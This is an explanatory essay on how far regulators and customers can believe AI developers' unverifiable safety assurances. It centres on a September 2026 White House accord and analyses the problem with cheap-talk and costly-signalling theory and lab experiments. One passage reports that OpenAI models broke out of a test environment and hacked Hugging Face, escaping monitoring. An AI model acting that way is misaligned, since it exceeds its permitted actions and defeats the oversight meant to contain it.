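# How much weight to give AI developers' unverifiable assurances

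## What an unverifiable assurance is and how it can change a belief

An assurance is a statement that an AI developer, or an AI agent acting for it, makes about what it has done, is doing or will do, so that others will rely on the statement. Developers assure regulators, customers, investors, business partners and the public that they have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, that they monitor it after release, or that they will hold it back if it proves unsafe. Often the people who hear an assurance cannot check it before they have to act on it. The assurance is then unverifiable for them, but they still have to decide how far to believe it.

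### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They wanted people to rely on the accord, writing that their steps would give customers and the "public confidence that the technology is operating as intended", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

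The document has four points, all about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day:

1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep the models from hacking into other systems.
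2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes what goes wrong.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside assessors, and sees to it that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord commits the companies more firmly in some sentences than in others. According to the paraphrase in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, every company that develops and deploys frontier models "should" have robust internal processes and controls. That is a view about good practice, and a company with no such controls could sign it without stating anything false. The closing line is stronger. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the signatories as writing that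 "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

A company that breaks the commitment faces no penalty under it. National Law Review points out that the signatories created no federal requirement, named no agency to supervise them and set up no certification process. Trump called the document "morally binding", which is a fair description of something that does not bind legally. An assurance of this sort, one that creates no specific enforceable duty when someone gives it, is an informal assurance, and so is a public pledge, a letter to an official or a remark in a meeting. (The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might still act against a company that broke its public word, a possibility that Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises.)

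Press accounts disagree about the third point. Sanger (2026) reported that the companies had promised to embed outside experts among the people who develop their models, and to let those experts blow the whistle on anything that looked wrong. These experts would be embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. In the wording that The Tribune and Tom's Hardware reproduce, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and the clause does not mention embedding or whistleblowing. Sanger connects the idea to an essay Amodei had written some weeks earlier arguing for slower development, and the reported promise may have come from that essay.

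The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reads the clause as letting each developer choose its own auditor, and approves because this avoids government licensing. National Law Review worries that the signatories set no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and did not promise to publish the reports, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. A company could meet the commitment as worded by choosing and paying an auditor and letting it into the building for only one week a year.

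The Joint Commitment had two forerunners. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced the first, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model), to share safety findings with one another and to publish more about what their models could and could not do. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. In May 2024, around an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies partly addressed this. They promised to publish safety frameworks,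 which are policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Sanger found that the 2026 document closely echoed the 2023 one. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the earlier pledge, told him that its makers already knew "that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough", and that Biden therefore followed it with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. Four of the seven companies that signed in 2023 signed again in 2026. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

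Trump also spoke that day of a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain how it would work. On 4 October, he announced a group under the director of national intelligence that would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Neither announcement made the four points legal duties. The Joint Commitment's terms are at least public, so a customer can compare later conduct with them. After a White House meeting with the leading developers in August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) had reported on rules that outsiders could not read.

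### What the speaker claims and what the recipient can see

"We tested it" is an assurance about a past fact, so it can be false only if the speaker is lying or mistaken. "We monitor it" describes a present practice, which may be real today and lapse next month without anyone telling the people who relied on it. "We will pause" is a promise about future conduct. A sincere speaker may still break it, because by then a rival may have moved ahead, investors may have lost patience or someone else may be in charge. Evidence that a developer is honest is therefore a strong reason to believe its reports about the past, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep its promises.

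Many real assurances combine a promise with a report on present practice. The Joint Commitment reads as a promise, but Sanger observes that many of the executives who came to the White House were already taking the steps in it. When a company that already has an independent board committee on safety agrees to the fourth point, it is both reporting what it does now and promising to keep the committee.

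A developer can give a false assurance in good faith, and this possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. More incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light over the following weeks. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounting, their layered early-warning systems had failed and they discovered virtually all of the cases after the fact. A developer that told its customers that spring that it monitored its models closely may have sincerely believed it.

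Some facts about an AI developer are hidden from everyone outside the company. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the evidence was in company emails. Customers could not have considered those emails before a newspaper obtained them.

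Some facts are clear to two parties but impossible to prove to a court. For example, an evaluator who has spent six months inside a developer may know that its internal safety team has no power to stop anything. The evaluator would still struggle to prove to a judge that the company failed to "empower" the team, because nobody has agreed on what the word measures. The Cato Institute raises the same problem with "robust", asking which agency or document would settle whether a company's controls qualify. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. They use "verifiable" for what a court could establish, which is narrower than the everyday sense of what the recipient can check, so "unprovable" is the safer word.

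The same fact can be hidden from one counterparty and known to another that cannot prove it. (A counterparty is anyone who deals with a developer and may rely on its word, whether as a customer, investor, partner, employee, rival, insurer or government buyer.) An auditor under the Joint Commitment may learn that the controls are weak, and it can then resign or refuse to sign off, even if it would lose a lawsuit. A bank that has built its customer service on the model learns nothing, because the developer need not publish the audit, and so it has no reason to act.

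### Weight as a likelihood ratio

The weight of an assurance is how far it should move the recipient's belief. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Take two types of developer, as a simplification. A careful developer does what it says, and a careless developer does not. The recipient starts with some probability that the developer is careful (the prior) and expresses it as odds, the probability of "careful" divided by the probability of "careless". On hearing the assurance, the recipient multiplies:

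odds after the assurance = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a developer would give the assurance if it were true, divided by the probability that they would give it if it were false. With the two types, this is the share of careful developers who would give the assurance divided by the share of careless developers who would.

A recipient who thinks a developer is 60% likely to be careful starts with odds of 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Careless developers may give an assurance almost as often as careful ones, because they lose nothing by giving it and everyone expects it. If careful developers give it 95% of the time and careless ones 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The assurance then raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.58, and the probability from 60% to about 61%. If careless developers gave it only 30% of the time,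 the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.17, and the assurance would raise the odds to 4.75 and the probability to about 83%.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 developers are careful, and 570 of those give the assurance. If 360 of the 400 careless developers also give it, then 570 of the 930 who give it are careful, or 61%. If only 120 of the careless developers give it, then 570 of 690 are careful, or 83%. The percentage is higher in the second case only because fewer careless developers give the assurance.

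Silence carries information as well, at least when the developer had the chance to speak. With the 60% prior and careful developers speaking 95% of the time, the figures run as follows:

| Careless developers who give the assurance | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the assurance | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 61% | 43% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 70% | 16% |
| 30% | 3.17 | 83% | 10% |
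| 10% | 9.50 | 93% | 8% |

In the top row, a developer gains one percentage point by giving an assurance and loses seventeen by staying silent. This partly explains why companies give assurances that persuade almost no one. It does not follow that Microsoft and Amazon deserve less trust for not signing the Joint Commitment, since even a careful company can have many reasons not to sign a document at a lunch.

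The weight people give an assurance is separate from the belief they end up with. An investor who starts at 60% and a critic who starts at 20% can agree that an assurance has a likelihood ratio of 3.17. The investor ends at 83% and the critic at 44%. Their remaining disagreement is about the prior, which reflects everything else they know about the company.

Repeating an assurance adds almost no evidence, because a careless developer who was willing to say it once is willing to say it ten times. After the first statement, the ratio for each further one is close to 1. Someone who wrongly counted ten statements of the 95-against-90 kind as separate evidence would multiply the odds by about 1.06 ten times and climb from 60% to about 72%.

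The percentages in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The examples also divide developers into two types, but a real company may be careful about biological risks and careless about network security, so the calculation has to be redone for each assurance. In real cases, it still matters whether a careless developer would have said the same thing. An earnest tone matters much less, because it helps only if careless developers can't produce it, and some of them will sound earnest because they believe what they are saying.

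By this measure, a signature on the Joint Commitment, taken alone, belongs near the top row of the table. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. He signed the commitment and told reporters it was only "a start". Huang also signed, though according to Tom's Hardware he had dismissed such fears as a "distraction". Since both men signed, a signature does little to distinguish their companies. It is close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice, bind no one and cannot be checked.

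A ratio rises when something makes the assurance less attractive to a careless developer. A costly signal, which is an act more burdensome for a careless developer than for a careful one, has this effect. A relational contract does too. This is an understanding that no court enforces, but that both sides keep because they value future dealings more than what they would gain by breaking it. Penalties and outside checks can also help, and the third point of the Joint Commitment has some promise as an outside check. A careless developer would hesitate to sign if it expected a competent auditor to examine its logs and publish the findings, but the present wording allows it to choose the auditor and keep the report private.

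## What costless statements can reveal

A statement with nothing to back it can still deserve weight if the speaker would be worse off for misleading the listener. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, whose employer must put her in either a demanding job or an easy one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would struggle in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way. Her claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the employer learns nothing from it.

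AI developers can be in either position. A developer that has just discovered intruders in its network will tell a security agency which systems they reached, because a false answer would send help to the wrong place. When it wants permission to release a model, it has a reason to call the model safe whether or not it is. Many dealings fall in between. The developer wants more freedom than a fully informed regulator would grant, but not unlimited freedom, because a serious accident would hurt the developer too.

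### A model of partly shared interests

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in such a case. A simple version of their model, with a developer and a regulator as the two parties, runs as follows:

1. The developer knows how safe its system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely.
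2. The developer sends a message, which costs nothing and which the regulator cannot check.
3. The regulator grants an amount of freedom equal to its best estimate of the system's safety.
4. The developer would like that amount plus *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted, and both sides know *b*.

If *b* = 0.05, a developer whose system has a safety of 0.60 wants a freedom of 0.65. If the regulator believed every report, the developer would report 0.65. If the regulator subtracted 0.05 from every report to correct for this, the developer would report 0.70, and each larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration. The regulator therefore cannot rely on any exact figure.

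Vague messages avoid this problem. Suppose the developer can only say "low", "middle" or "high", and the regulator responds as if the true value were the midpoint of the range that word covers. A developer that wants slightly more freedom must then exaggerate by a whole range, and the regulator's response may be further from what the developer wants than its response to the truth would be.

For this to work, a developer exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between them. If the lower range has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, the lower midpoint is *L*/2 below the boundary and the upper midpoint is *M*/2 above it. The developer wants to be *b* above the boundary, so it is indifferent when *L*/2 + *b* = *M*/2 − *b*, which gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*. Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, of which the lowest has length *L*, the lengths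 add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* distinguishable messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the developer can use at most three. "Low" covers 0 to 0.13, "middle" 0.13 to 0.47 and "high" 0.47 to 1. The regulator responds with freedoms of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73, respectively. A developer at 0.10, which wants 0.15, does better by saying "low" than "middle", because 0.07 is closer to 0.15 than 0.30 is.

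The most reassuring message is the least precise one. A developer at 0.50 and a developer at 0.95 both say "high", so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, although the same word rules out every developer below 0.47. As *b* grows, "high" comes to cover almost everyone:

| Extra freedom the developer wants (*b*) | Most messages possible | Range of the most reassuring message | Cut in the regulator's average squared error |
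|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

At *b* = 0.25 the condition fails even for two messages, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1. Every developer would choose the more reassuring message, so the regulator would learn nothing from it.

The cut-off of 0.25 depends on the assumptions that all values are equally likely and that losses are squared, and nobody has measured *b* for a real developer. Closer interests also lead to better communication under somewhat broader assumptions, according to Blume, Lai and Lim's (2017) survey *Strategic Information Transmission*. The model also allows a less cynical reading of vague wording such as "robust" in the Joint Commitment. A company may use the word to be evasive, but even a company with honest intentions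 could not make a much more precise claim believable by words alone.

These figures describe the most that talk can achieve. Another outcome is always possible, in which the regulator ignores everything a developer says. The developer then has no reason to choose its words with care, so the regulator is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People usually start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

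### Two tests for a promise

With a promise, the listener also has to ask whether the speaker will still want to keep it later. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests. A promise is *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when said between friends who want to eat together.

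A developer might tell a regulator "we will pause if the model is dangerous", and the regulator might believe it and relax its supervision. The promise doesn't change how much a pause would reduce the developer's sales or set it back against competitors. It is therefore self-committing only if the danger would hurt the developer more than the pause would, perhaps because the model could attack the developer's own network. It is not self-signalling, because a developer that never meant to pause would benefit just as much from lighter supervision.

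The same promise may be more credible when a developer makes it to a rival. Game theorists describe two hunters who can each hunt a stag or rabbits. If both hunt the stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose pausing is like hunting the stag, so that pausing together is best and pausing alone is worst. A developer that expects its rival to believe the promise and pause will then want to pause too, since 9 is more than 8, which makes the promise self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because a developer that plans to carry on would also like its rival to pause, since it would then get 8 instead of 7.

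The economist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise deserves no belief. Farrell and Rabin find his argument strong but suspect that talk would help the hunters a good deal. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking to each other about prices, which would make little sense if invitations to cooperate never worked.

If instead each developer would rather continue while its rival pauses than have both pause, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. The promise to pause then fails both tests. An outsider judging how seriously to take a developer's offer to slow down if others do should therefore find out what the developer would gain by being the only one to continue.

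The credibility of the promise "We will report incidents to you" depends heavily on what the regulator does with the reports. If the regulator helps to contain the damage and warns other companies, a developer whose model weights have gone missing has good reason to report the loss, so the promise is self-committing for incidents of that kind. If the regulator fines the developer for every report, and most incidents would otherwise stay hidden, the regulator's belief in the promise can give the developer more reason to break it, because the regulator will take silence to mean that nothing has happened. The promise will usually fail the self-signalling test as well, since a developer that intends to hide its incidents has the most to gain from a regulator that trusts its silence.

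A regulator can make a developer's promise to report more believable by changing how it treats developers that report. It can do less to make a promise to pause believable, because much of the harm to a developer that pauses comes from rivals and investors.

### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Developers usually speak to more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a claim is more believable if made to two audiences together than to each in private. In their model, the world has two possible states, each audience chooses between two actions, and the speaker's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences.

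Suppose a developer's new model is either powerful or modest. Investors will put in more money if they think it is powerful, and the regulator will impose restrictions if it thinks so. Each audience has two numbers, one for the case where the model is powerful and one for the case where it is modest. Each number is how much better off the developer is when that audience believes the truth than when it believes the opposite. The developer can speak credibly to one audience in private if neither of that audience's numbers is negative. It can speak credibly in public if, when the two audiences' numbers are added for each case, neither total is negative.

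In the invented figures below, the first number in each pair is for a powerful model and the second for a modest one.

| Case | Investors | Regulator | Sum | Where the developer can be believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | +5, −3 | −3, +5 | +2, +2 | Only in public |
| One-sided discipline | +5, +1 | −3, +5 | +2, +6 | In public, and to investors in private |
| Subversion | +5, +1 | −8, +5 | −3, +6 | Only to investors in private |

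In the top row, the developer is tempted to exaggerate the model's power to investors and understate it to the regulator, so neither can believe what it says in private. A public statement can't do both, and the developer does better by being honest. In the middle row, the developer has reason to be frank with its investors. The regulator can believe its public statements too, because the developer wants to keep its investors' trust. In the bottom row, restrictions would hurt the developer so much that it would publicly deny that a powerful model was powerful. Investors therefore learn nothing from the public statement, though they could have believed a private one.

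Publicity helps in the top row because the two audiences reward opposite claims. But investors and regulators both like to hear that a system is safe and well controlled. A developer with an unsafe system therefore has two incentives to tell the same lie, which together make honesty less attractive. The Joint Commitment is a claim of this kind, so publicity alone does not make it more believable.

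A developer may also prefer to say nothing in public even when the public would believe it. If investors would fund the developer and the regulator would leave it alone without further information, then with the figures in the top row the developer gets 5 from staying silent and only 2 from telling the truth, whichever state is real. Farrell and Gibbons expect that such a speaker might refuse to speak in public but willingly give meaningless assurances in private. A regulator who hears a reassuring account in private should ask whether the developer would repeat it in front of its investors.

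Honesty to each audience in private guarantees honesty in public only in the two-state model. McLean (*A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, 2008) allowed three types of speaker and found cases where a speaker can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov (*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*) found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what a speaker communicates to the first.

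### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the Crawford and Sobel model on students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer showed one student, the sender, a secret number: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender sent a message about it to another student, the receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most if the receiver chose the secret number plus *d*. The students were anonymous and no two were paired more than once, so a sender could not build a reputation with a receiver.

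A correlation of 1 between secret numbers and messages means the messages reveal the numbers completely, and 0 means they reveal nothing. The predictions below are for the most informative outcome the theory allows.

| Gap between the players' interests (*d*) | Numbers and messages: predicted | Observed | Messages and actions: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
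| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages became less informative as interests moved apart, as the theory predicts. But except in the top row, where the theory predicts complete honesty, senders revealed more than predicted. Receivers also relied on the messages more than predicted, and when interests were furthest apart this cost them money. They earned 65.8 points on average, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The messages contained information, but receivers gave them too much weight. When a sender said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25. Over 31 rounds, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that players learned to do better.

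*A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* returned to this experiment and found that senders had shifted the receivers' average choice in every version, which the theory says they cannot do. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of later experiments, which fit the same pattern. Senders simply add something to the true number, whereas the model predicts that they will divide the scale into ranges. A listener who knows roughly how much people add can learn more from their statements than the theory allows.

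People also keep promises they could safely break. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a game once. Player A could stay out, in which case both got $5, or trust player B. If A trusted, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. An A who got nothing could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled badly, and the experimenters never told A. A purely selfish B would keep the $14, and an A who foresaw this would stay out.

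In some sessions B could first send A a free-form message, and those who promised to roll cooperated far more. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. In their model, B rolls if 14 − 10*gp* is less than 10, where *g* is B's sensitivity to guilt and *p* is B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling. If *p* is 0.4, B rolls only if *g* is above 1. If a promise raises *p* to 0.8, a *g* above 0.5 is enough.

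*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under double-blind conditions gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the players probably weren't keeping their word to look good to an onlooker. Guilt may be only part of the reason they kept it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, found that changes in what people think others expect did not explain the effect of promises, and suggests that people value keeping their word for its own sake.

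The wording matters a great deal. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did with no messages at all. Six executives signing one prepared page looks more like the follow-up than the original experiment.

### Why companies may be less honest than students

In these experiments, one person makes a promise, feels bound by it and decides whether to keep it. In a company, an executive may make the promise, a lawyer may settle its wording, and two years later a successor who never spoke to the regulator may decide whether to keep it. The successor may feel more guilt towards employees and shareholders than towards the people who relied on the promise. A developer that holds back a leading model may also give up a large part of its revenue, whereas Player B gave up $4 to be honest.

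Why the students were honest also matters. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish explanations based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, from those based on limited strategic thinking, in which people start from the truth and do not fully work out how to exploit the listener. A company can weaken both sources of honesty by dividing the work so that nobody has to tell an outright lie and by paying specialists to predict how each audience will react to a draft.

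In one respect, lying is harder for a company than for a student in a computer experiment. If a company makes a false statement about safety testing, some of the engineers who did the tests may refuse to go along with it or may talk to a reporter. It would help a regulator to ask who inside the company knows the facts behind an assurance, and whether those people saw the text before it was released.

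## When the cost of an act makes an assurance believable

A developer can support its assurances by doing something a less scrupulous developer would not want to copy, such as holding back a model it could sell or stopping training on one it could finish. How much this shows about the developer depends on what a developer that was only pretending to care would lose by doing the same.

### The separating condition

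Spence worked this out for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker 2. Education costs the less able worker *y* and the able worker *y*/2, and it doesn't make either more productive.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Education beyond *y*\* earns nothing extra, so each applicant gets either exactly *y*\* or none.

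- A less able worker goes without if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means that *y*\* is more than 1.
- An able worker gets the education if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means that *y*\* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. If it is 1.5, the able worker pays 0.75 to earn 1 more, while the less able worker would have to pay 1.5 for the same raise.

The same reasoning applies to a careful and a careless developer. An act tells them apart if

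cost to the careful developer < benefit of being believed < cost to the careless developer

The separating condition is that a regulator's trust must be worth more than the act costs a careful developer but less than it costs a careless one. Suppose that trust is worth 50 to any developer, and that holding back a model costs a careful developer 20 and a careless one 80. The careful developer would gain 30 by holding the model back and the careless one would lose 30, so only the careful developer does it. If holding back costs the careless developer only 40, that developer gains 10 by doing it too. Both then hold their models back, and the regulator can't tell from this which one is careful.

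A high cost is therefore not enough. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for those who have the quality the employer wants. A pause might satisfy this if the careful developer had already planned time for safety work and the careless one had promised investors an early launch. But a careless developer with nothing ready to launch could lose less by pausing than a careful one with a finished product. Spence also points out that a signal can be informative for one kind of job and not for another. Similarly, a pause may be good evidence that a developer worries about its models' behaviour but poor evidence that it protects its network.

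Developers' costs vary, so an act rarely separates careful developers from careless ones perfectly. Suppose careful developers' costs are spread evenly between 10 and 60, and careless developers' costs between 40 and 90. With a benefit of 50, 80% of the careful developers act and 20% of the careless ones do. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing a developer act would raise a 60% belief that it is careful to 86%. Larger rewards from regulators or customers make the act weaker evidence. If the benefit rises to 80, all the careful developers act, but so do 80% of the careless ones. The ratio drops to 1.25, and the belief rises only to 65%.

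Signals can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 makes able workers spend more on education without giving employers any new information. Likewise, if a pause is already long enough to deter careless developers, extending it doesn't make it a better signal. The extension may still be worthwhile because a pause can give engineers time to fix a dangerous model, whereas education in Spence's example doesn't improve anyone's work.

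### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon brought this idea into the study of international relations in 1997, distinguishing two ways a government can make a threat believable. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back whatever happens, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that there are four kinds of cost, because costs can differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

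| | The sender pays whether or not it keeps its word | The amount depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | Sunk cost | Reducible cost: the sender recovers some of it by keeping its word |
| Paid later | Installment cost | Tied hands: the sender pays only if it breaks its word |

Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the government must keep paying to guard and staff it. His most everyday example of a reducible cost is a person who packs their bags before threatening to move out. Packing is a nuisance, but it makes leaving easier. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost.

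The two kinds that depend on later conduct have an advantage for honest developers, who are less likely to incur the cost. Suppose a developer promises to delay a dangerous model and will lose 100 if it breaks the promise. If a careful developer has a 10% chance of breaking it and a careless one has an 80% chance, their expected costs are 10 and 80. If making the promise brings a benefit of 50, only the careful developer will make it. A refundable deposit of 100 gives the same figures, but the developer has already paid it, so nobody has to collect the money later.

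Concern for its reputation can hold a developer to a promise even without a formal penalty. A commentator on Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that walking back even a soft promise harms the developer, though how much depends on the circumstances.

Careful and careless developers both pay a sunk cost, so it has to distinguish them in another way. A testing laboratory might do this if the careful developer would have needed most of the equipment anyway, because the laboratory would then add less to its expenses. Installment costs can be weak signals too, because the developer may be able to stop paying. A developer that announces ten years of outside testing may cancel it in year two, so listeners should give less weight to the later years unless something else holds the developer to them.

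### What people believe when they see a cost

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description of X's threat included one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, for instance, X had paid the amount and could not recover it. In the reducible version, X would get the whole amount back if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

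| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. With the other three kinds of cost, the threat was on average slightly less believable at a low cost than at no cost, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fearon had suspected that a half-hearted signal might backfire by revealing that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one, and the results are at least compatible with that.

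Quek wrote in the abstract of the journal version, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), that each kind can improve credibility when the costs are high. The evidence for installment costs is weaker than this suggests. A high installment cost did better than a low one, but its advantage over no cost (4.35 against 4.00) was not statistically significant. Quek interprets this as people discounting future costs.

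The rows are also hard to compare. Ratings in the "no cost" column range from 3.11 to 4.45 even though none of those threats carried a cost, so the wording alone must have influenced people. And participants were judging an imaginary threat of war, which is quite different from a company's promise about safety.

A more important limit for anyone assessing a developer is that the experiment measured what people believe when they see a cost, and those beliefs may be wrong. In earlier experiments that Quek describes in the same paper, players in a game could pay to show their resolve. Those with more at stake paid more often, so the payment was informative, but opponents who saw it were no more likely to give way. A developer's costly act may likewise deserve more or less weight than its audience gives it.

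### Applying the theory to AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the four kinds of cost to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tied hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-running verification of AI systems as installment costs, and investment in models that are easier to interpret as a reducible cost. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that impose a cost on the sender if it fails to follow through. That definition fits tied hands well but leaves out sunk costs, which an honest sender also bears.

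The study compared OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a report on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers received the card well, but CSET judged it a weak signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET read this as an installment cost, in which Anthropic gave up future revenue to avoid encouraging the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

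According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei has since said that the decision lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. That may well be true, but the separating condition concerns the cost a developer expects when it decides. OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", so few people can have known in 2022 how much a chatbot would be worth. Anthropic probably expected to give up much less than it did. Outsiders also had to take Anthropic's word for how close Claude was to being ready.

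Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, studied the same problem using evolutionary game theory, which examines how strategies spread or die out over many encounters. She argues that the cost of a signal and the difficulty of faking it are two ways of describing one thing. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't do the same, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. On this view, a regulator can also look for acts that are hard to fake, even if they don't hurt the developer. A developer that lets an outsider read six months of monitoring logs may spend very little, but one that did no monitoring would have to forge the logs.

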